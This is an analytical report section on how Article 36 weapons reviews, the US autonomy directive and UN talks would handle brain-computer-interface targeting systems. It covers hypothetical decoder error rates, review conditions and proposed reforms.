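Suppose that over 100 shifts an operator deliberately fires ten times and the decoder fires twice by mistake. The log contains the same entry for all 12 shots, and the entry is correct for ten. Suppose also that one in 20 deliberate shots hits a civilian, compared with half of the mistaken ones. On average, deliberate fire would then account for 0.5 shots that hit civilians, and decoder errors for 1. If investigators saw only these cases, two-thirds would involve a decoder error, even though the decoder was right for five in six of all shots. A court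 that relied on the decoder's overall accuracy could therefore convict an operator who had not decided to fire.

Experts could re-examine the raw signals, but the brain's response to a shovel may look the same as its response to a rifle. The signals would also not show whether the soldier believed the farmer was a combatant. To determine that, investigators would still need testimony, radio messages, the images on the screen and evidence of the soldier's earlier conduct.

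The soldier might object to the use of the data. The Rome Statute protects the accused from being compelled to testify or confess guilt, and White thinks a defendant could probably refuse to provide incriminating brain data. A log made by army equipment during a mission is a harder case, because the army already has it and needs nothing more from the soldier. Soldiers should at least be told before they put on the device that it may create evidence against them.

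The army's possession of the log could also harm an innocent soldier. The army might refuse, on security grounds, to give the defence the only record that could show the decoder had fired by mistake.

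## Whether legal reviews of new weapons can cope

In the case of the farmer with the shovel, the army knew before the mission that its drone sometimes fired without the soldier's endorsement. A weapons review is supposed to catch this kind of problem before anyone uses the weapon. No state is publicly known to have reviewed a brain-controlled weapon, so how a review would handle one can only be examined through a hypothetical case. By contrast, the United States has had rules for weapons with autonomous functions since 2012.

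### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other international law that binds them. In *No More Humans?*, an outline of a research project on enhanced soldiers, Moulin notes that, as the article is worded, this duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. A state that buys a finished drone abroad must therefore review it too.

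The article doesn't prescribe a procedure. States need not publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them. There is no official count of the states that conduct reviews, but specialists mostly estimate that one to two dozen of the more than 170 parties have a regular procedure. According to Koecke, the duty has arguably become customary law, which would also bind states outside the Protocol, but that would not make it easier to see who complies.

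### How the United States reviews weapons

The United States never ratified the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. The US Army had a regulation on these reviews by 1979. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, adds requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

According to the Congressional Research Service, developers must show that such a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. Its interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. Three senior officials must approve covered weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review for "urgent military need".

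The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. A commander who decides where, when and why to use it may be exercising enough judgment. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, which might include targeting systems such as Maven.

Congress requires the Pentagon to explain changes to the directive within 30 days and to report every year, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires it to notify Congress of waivers. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the act adds provisions on legal reviews.

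On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether this left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A defence bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons. The bill would also require human judgment but does not define it.

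Legal review may soon become more important. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon has adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Early in 2026 it took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to give up its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If suppliers can't set their own limits, much more depends on who decides what is lawful and how carefully they decide it.

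### Reviewing a helmet that picks targets

Suppose an army submits for legal review an EEG helmet that selects targets for an armed drone. Software crops pictures of people from the drone's video and shows them to an operator, four per second. When the helmet's decoder detects a P300, the brain's response to something rare and relevant, the drone fires a small missile at the person in the picture.

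The reviewers first define what they are reviewing. An EEG helmet on its own injures nobody and would pass at once, so they review the whole system, including the decoder, the image software, the drone, the missile, the calibration procedure and the operator's training.

Next, the reviewers establish the drone's normal use, since a review isn't meant to cover every possible abuse. The army says it will use the drone against infantry in open country, but it plans to issue it to a brigade that also patrols villages, so the reviewers have to consider its use in villages as well.

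In tests, each of 30 operators looks at 2,000 pictures, of which 100 show armed fighters and 1,900 show unarmed civilians. On average, the system selects 90 of the fighters and 95 of the civilians, so more than half of its missiles would be aimed at civilians. This 5% error rate for civilians is fair to the technology, because Koecke cites a 2017 US Army study in which people had to respond to a person with a gun and spare a person without one, and the median error rates were between 5% and 12%. The number of civilians selected ranges from 19 with the best operator to 285 with the worst.

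| Question | What the reviewers find | Result if the drone fires at once |
|---|---|---|
| Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon? | No treaty bans EEG helmets or armed drones | Pass |
| Does it cause unnecessary suffering? | The warhead is an ordinary one | Pass |
| Can the operator direct it at lawful targets only? | The P300 shows that a picture stood out, not why | Fail |
| Can the operator avoid excessive civilian harm? | A cropped picture leaves out the people standing nearby | Fail |
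| Does it spare people who surrender? | A man with raised hands and a rifle at his feet may evoke the same response | Fail |
| Does it respect the operator's own rights? | The helmet comes off and doesn't stimulate, but it stores brain data | Pass, with limits on how the army uses the data |

The army then submits a second version, in which the drone no longer fires when the decoder detects a P300. Instead, the operator gets five seconds to look at a wider, live view of each selected person and must press a switch to attack. In tests, operators reject 93 of the 95 civilians and confirm 86 of the 90 fighters, so about 2% of the attacks would be aimed at civilians.

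Showing 2,000 pictures takes a little over eight minutes, and the second look at the 185 selections takes another 15. The army may decide that the helmet is no longer worth having, but the extra time does not make it unlawful.

The reviewers reject the version that fires at once and approve the other on these conditions:

- Nobody in the unit, including the commander, can disable the switch.
- Operators calibrate the helmet and pass a short test before each shift.
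- They use it only while seated, because movement disturbs the signal.
- The army keeps it out of villages until it has tested it with crowds.
- A new decoder, sensor, missile or kind of mission requires another review.

These conditions would have prevented the farmer's death in the earlier example, where a commander had disabled the switch. But they work only if the unit receives them as orders and technical locks, and they don't just stay in a classified legal file.

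### Helmet, decoder or soldier

Lawyers disagree about which part of this system is the "means of warfare". Moulin shows that official definitions vary, using national documents published between 2012 and 2018 and a British manual from 2004. The last two columns of the table apply those definitions to the helmet and to a headset that stimulates the operator's brain but has no connection to the weapon.

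| Country | What counts as a means of warfare | Targeting helmet | Stimulation headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons with the equipment and personnel they need to work | Yes | Probably not, since the drone works without it |
| Germany | Also instruments that affect offensive or defensive capacities without being weapons | Yes | Probably |
| France | Weapons, projectiles and substances | Doubtful | Probably not |
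| United Kingdom | The same as weapons | Only as part of the armed drone | No |

Some scholars would include the soldier in legal reviews. Patrick Lin, Maxwell Mehlman and Keith Abney suggest treating all soldiers as weapons, enhanced or not, to avoid having to decide when a cyborg becomes one. Heather Harrison Dinniss and Jann Kleffner reply that the technology, not the person, provides the offensive capability. Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja take a middle position, arguing that a soldier with an implanted BCI becomes part of a means of warfare because the person is hard to separate from the weapon system. They think the soldier would become a weapon only after losing free will and turning into something like a remotely controlled body.

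Koecke also considers the soldier part of a means of warfare but not a weapon. She argues that an enemy can fire a captured rifle but can't use a captured BCI operator's system without that person's mental command. This is not a good test, because a rifle with a fingerprint lock would also work only for its owner, and nobody would call the owner's finger a means of warfare. An EEG helmet can also be recalibrated for somebody else.

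The role of the operator's brain in the system matters more to a legal review than the location of the electrodes. The targeting helmet uses the operator's brain to classify images, so reviewers need to know how often those classifications are wrong, and they would need to know this even if the electrodes were implanted.

They can get it without calling the soldier a means of warfare. The label has little practical benefit, and it may encourage people to think of soldiers as equipment. Gielas warns that implants could lead armies to recast combatants as biological "platforms", and that their legal protections might suffer. Koecke rightly insists that her operator remains a combatant with all the protections of that status, but this also shows that the label adds little.

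### Devices that never fire

The army would probably have to review the stimulation headset under the German definition, but would not under the British one. Yet a device that makes operators less cautious could affect who dies as much as a change to the missile would.

UNIDIR interprets the duty broadly, to cover equipment that plays a role in carrying out attacks. But nearly everything an army issues plays some role in an attack, so this interpretation might cover coffee as well as a headset that keeps operators awake. UNIDIR also says in its report that some neurotechnology might shape or even trigger a soldier's intention, which undermines the usual assumption that a weapon carries out an intention the soldier already has.

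A workable limit would be to review a device or drug only if there is evidence that it changes whom its users attack or how well they judge their own decisions. Coffee would presumably be exempt, but modafinil might need review because it made sleep-deprived volunteers overconfident in the Canadian experiment.

States could also treat how they use a device as a "method of warfare", which in American usage means how warfare is conducted. A headset might fall outside review as equipment, but an order for drone crews to wear it through 20-hour shifts would be harder to exclude from review.

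### A decoder that changes every day

Unlike a rifle, a decoder changes after it passes its legal review, because its users recalibrate it to keep up with drifting brain signals. The manufacturer may also retrain it on new data.

The American directive partly addresses this. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon must go through testing and evaluation again if machine learning changes how it operates. Read literally, this rule could require new tests every morning.

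A short daily test could provide some assurance. Suppose the army claims that an improved decoder wrongly selects fewer than one civilian in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of getting through n pictures of civilians without a mistake would be

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

An operator who wrongly selects one picture in 1,000 on average has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 pictures without a wrong selection. Getting through 3,000 without one is therefore fairly strong evidence that the operator's error rate is below one in 1,000, and at four pictures a second the test takes 12 and a half minutes. Supporting a claim of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 pictures and about 21 hours.

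Daily testing can catch a badly calibrated helmet, but it can't show that error rates are as low as automatic firing would require. Even if the system wrongly selected one civilian in 1,000, a drone that filmed 10,000 civilians during a shift would attack about ten of them. Operators would also learn to recognise the test pictures, so the army would need a steady supply of new ones.

Reviewers could approve a calibration procedure instead of a particular decoder. They would limit what calibration may change and set a test that every calibrated decoder has to pass. This resembles approving a rifle together with instructions for adjusting its sights.

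Retraining by the manufacturer needs a stricter rule, because small changes add up. If each update may raise the share of civilians selected by up to half a percentage point, 20 updates can raise it from 5% to 15% without exceeding that limit. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the one the reviewers approved, not the one before it.

### Testing the operator and the machine together

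Engineers can measure the decoder, doctors can check whether the helmet is safe to wear, and weapons testers can fire the missile at a range, but none of these tests shows how a crew will behave after months of using the system.

Suppose crews use the approved helmet for three months in nearly empty country, where almost everyone it selects is a fighter. Once the army has tested the system with crowds and lifted the restriction, they move to a village. In the original tests, operators rejected 93 of 95 wrongly selected civilians. If the crews have got used to confirming the helmet's selections and now reject only 76, they will attack 19 civilians instead of two for every 2,000 pictures, even though the helmet, drone and missile still work as they did when the reviewers approved them.

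A good test would therefore use experienced crews, some of them tired, and include long periods in which the machine was right. The testers would have to be independent of the company selling the helmet. The American rules on realistic testing and understandable interfaces provide a basis for such tests, but the Congressional Research Service's summary of them doesn't mention brain signals. UNIDIR adds that culture, training and context influence neural activity, so results from one group of soldiers may not apply to another.

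Some conditions can't be tested. No ethics board would allow researchers to expose volunteers to real fire to study their brain activity. Reviewers have to allow for this with a margin of safety, for instance by requiring a lower error rate in the laboratory than they would accept in battle.

### Koecke's two tests

Koecke makes the most detailed published attempt to apply Article 36 to brain-controlled weapons. She applies it to both versions of the machine gun she describes, one that fires when the soldier imagines pressing a button and one that fires as soon as the soldier's brain responds to a target.

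She finds the consciously commanded gun lawful because its operator, like the operator of an ordinary remote-controlled gun, can hesitate, look around and decide not to fire. The operator can therefore distinguish fighters from civilians and weigh the expected harm.

For the reaction-triggered gun she borrows the idea of meaningful human control from the debate on autonomous weapons. The operator must be able to predict, with reasonable certainty, that the gun will attack only lawful targets. She breaks this down into three requirements, which she takes from work by Jonathan Kwik:

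- The operator understands the situation and knows when their own reactions are reliable.
- The operator can choose whether the weapon suits the mission.
- During the mission, the operator can adjust the weapon, supervise it and stop an attack.

Koecke says training and simulations could satisfy the first two requirements. The reaction-triggered gun fails the last one because it fires before the operator can veto the shot, and she concludes that it is unlawful under any circumstances. Good test results would not make the gun lawful, because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians continues after testing ends.

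Koecke's conclusion about the consciously commanded gun is too generous. She shows that the soldier can make a lawful decision, but a decoder has to carry it out, and decoders make mistakes. The International Committee of the Red Cross's guide to weapons reviews, which she cites, calls for testing the targeting mechanism's reliability. The gun should therefore pass review only if those tests show that the mechanism is reliable.

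Her conclusion about the reaction-triggered gun is sound for the use she has in mind, in which the soldier has to tell fighters from civilians, but it is less convincing as a ban on every use. If a ship used the same technology only against incoming missiles, in a stretch of sea with no aircraft or other vessels, the operator still couldn't veto a shot, but there would be nobody to hit by mistake. A review could approve that use and reject the one on land.

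Koecke also argues that banning reaction-triggered weapons would not put an army at a disadvantage because it would slow both sides equally, but this is true only if the enemy obeys the ban. A better reason to doubt that armies need these weapons is that image-recognition software can already classify a picture faster than a brain can produce a P300. An army will probably use the software alone when speed is decisive, and will want the soldier to decide consciously when judgement is.

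Koecke acknowledges that other lawyers would consider precautions and military necessity only when someone plans a particular attack, not when a state reviews a weapon. On that view, a state could lawfully buy the reaction-triggered gun, but its commanders would have to take constant care in using it. The American directive might also allow the gun, since a commander's decision about where and when to deploy it could count as appropriate human judgment.

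The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A developer could argue that the soldier's P300 counts as a selection, while a critic could argue that the soldier has selected nothing and the gun is autonomous. The classification could affect how much scrutiny the gun gets, so the next version of the directive should state that a selection has to be a deliberate choice.

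### Lawful weapons that escalate

A weapon can be used in compliance with every rule of targeting and still widen a war. Suppose the approved helmet helps an operator to find and destroy a radar station, with no civilians nearby. The station is a military objective, so the attack is lawful. But if the enemy also uses the radar to watch for nuclear missiles, its leaders may fear that a nuclear strike is coming. This would be inadvertent escalation, and the legal review of the helmet would not have identified the risk.

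A reviewer can rarely tell by examining a drone whether an attack with it would break the UN Charter's ban on the use of force between states, because that depends mainly on a government's reasons for going to war. This difficulty remains even if Article 36's reference to "any other rule of international law" includes the ban.

The American rules do more to prevent accidental escalation. Weapons have to stay within the intended area and time, and their designers have to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures. A drone that turned back when it lost its data link would be less likely to stray across a border. The rules help much less with inadvertent escalation, because testing cannot show where a rival's thresholds lie.

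The senior review could fill part of this gap, since it includes the Pentagon's top policy official, whose staff know more about rivals than weapons testers do. Gallego has asked a question of this kind, about whether adversaries might exploit incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access and bases abroad. But the waiver for "urgent military need" weakens this safeguard, because such a need is most likely to arise in a crisis, when a malfunction or misread attack is most dangerous.

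A separate assessment of escalation would be more useful than expanding the legal review to include it. It could cover what an opponent would see if the weapon failed, how long its owner would have to recall it, and whether it could hit systems that also serve nuclear forces. The assessors would have to repeat it for each region, since a drone that causes little alarm in one place could be very provocative in another.

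### What existing reviews can already do

Defenders of the present system can point out that none of this requires a new treaty. Article 36 covers methods as well as weapons, and the duty to review begins when a state studies a new weapon, while lawyers can still influence its design. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" lets reviewers accept one use and forbid another. They can also attach conditions and insist on another review after an important change. Israel, which is not a party to the Protocol either, has raised the possibility of reviewing brain-machine interfaces, according to Moulin.

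A legal review is not the only safeguard. Garamone (2023) notes in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to foresee every attack.

This defence is right about the law, since nothing in Article 36 would have stopped the reviewers in the helmet example from asking the right questions. But it describes only what a conscientious state could do. Most parties aren't known to conduct regular reviews, and those that do are judging weapons their own armed forces want. If a state approved the version that fired at once, other governments might not find out until after it had killed someone.

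### Proposed repairs

UNIDIR recommends that designers consider IHL from the earliest stages. This is a sensible and inexpensive precaution, since they might otherwise spend years on a device that nobody may lawfully use. Many neurotechnology developers already deal with medical ethics boards, which protect the person wearing the device but not the people a drone linked to it might attack. UNIDIR also calls for detailed data logs and independent oversight of testing, which would both help reviewers check a manufacturer's claims.

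An emergency stop is simple for a helmet but may not be for an implant. UNIDIR warns that engineers would have to find a way to interrupt an implanted system without endangering the operator's brain. Where possible, the stop should cut the link to the weapon and leave the implant running.

Gielas proposes boards that would certify BCIs shown to reduce harm to civilians. Armies could make funding depend on rigorous trials, and certified devices could receive faster regulatory approval or easier export. Funding conditions are a good idea because they take effect before a company has built anything. Faster approval is riskier because a certificate granted to one version of a decoder could reduce scrutiny of the next.

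Gielas also suggests narrow bans modeled on the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed one kind of laser without stopping the development of others. One such ban could cover invasive military BCIs. It would protect soldiers from unnecessary surgery, but it would protect civilians poorly, because it would ban an implant that fires a weapon only on a deliberate command and still permit the EEG helmet that fires on a reaction.

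Her other option, prohibiting BCIs from directly controlling weapons, addresses the problem much more directly. Pilots could still steer a drone with a BCI but would have to fire with a physical switch. But inspectors would have trouble verifying such a ban, because a software update could let the BCI fire the weapon without visibly changing the equipment.

Gielas also reports the idea of having patent offices look for harmful inventions. The offices might spot some civilian devices early, but their examiners know little about warfare, and an army can keep its most sensitive work out of published patents.

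For AI teaming, the main proposal is to extend the rules to software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the American directive should cover programs that choose targets and direct weapons, not just drones and missiles. But it describes this scope in two ways. Its formal definition covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude a system like Maven as long as a person approves each strike. Elsewhere, the paper proposes covering any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include Maven today.

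The broader version is better for civilians, because a recommendation can cause a mistaken strike even when a person approves it. It would also cover a lot of software, perhaps including programs that sort satellite images, so the Pentagon would need lighter reviews for tools with less influence over targets. CSIS supports wider coverage and also wants American forces to adopt autonomy faster, which suggests that opponents of autonomous weapons are not the only people who want wider coverage. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more limited update.

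### UNESCO and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2025 UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which is not legally binding. It is one of a group of civilian initiatives that, according to UNIDIR, aim to protect mental privacy, personal autonomy and freedom from coercion. UNIDIR finds that none of them has so far considered military uses.

An army could still borrow rules from civilian neurotechnology ethics. Rules on consent and brain data would help a soldier ordered to wear a targeting helmet, but not the civilians in its pictures, because the field is mainly concerned with the person whose brain the device reads or stimulates.

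Chile's experience suggests that military rules should be specific. In 2021 it became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Critics objected that terms associated with the reform, such as "mental integrity", were too vague for courts to apply. A rule that no weapon may fire without a deliberate physical act would be much easier to apply than a general right to cognitive freedom on the battlefield.

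Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The forum works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. About 30 countries have called for a preemptive ban, which the United States does not support, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In November 2026 governments agreed to start work on international rules for these weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that the forum's expert group had already considered proposals for political declarations and for regulation. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

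The negotiators' definitions could determine whether reaction-triggered weapons are covered, even though they are not writing rules for BCIs. If they define an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without human involvement, the makers of the EEG helmet could claim that it falls outside the rules because a person is wearing it. If they require a person to decide on an attack and have time to cancel it, the version that fires immediately would be prohibited, even if the text did not mention the brain.
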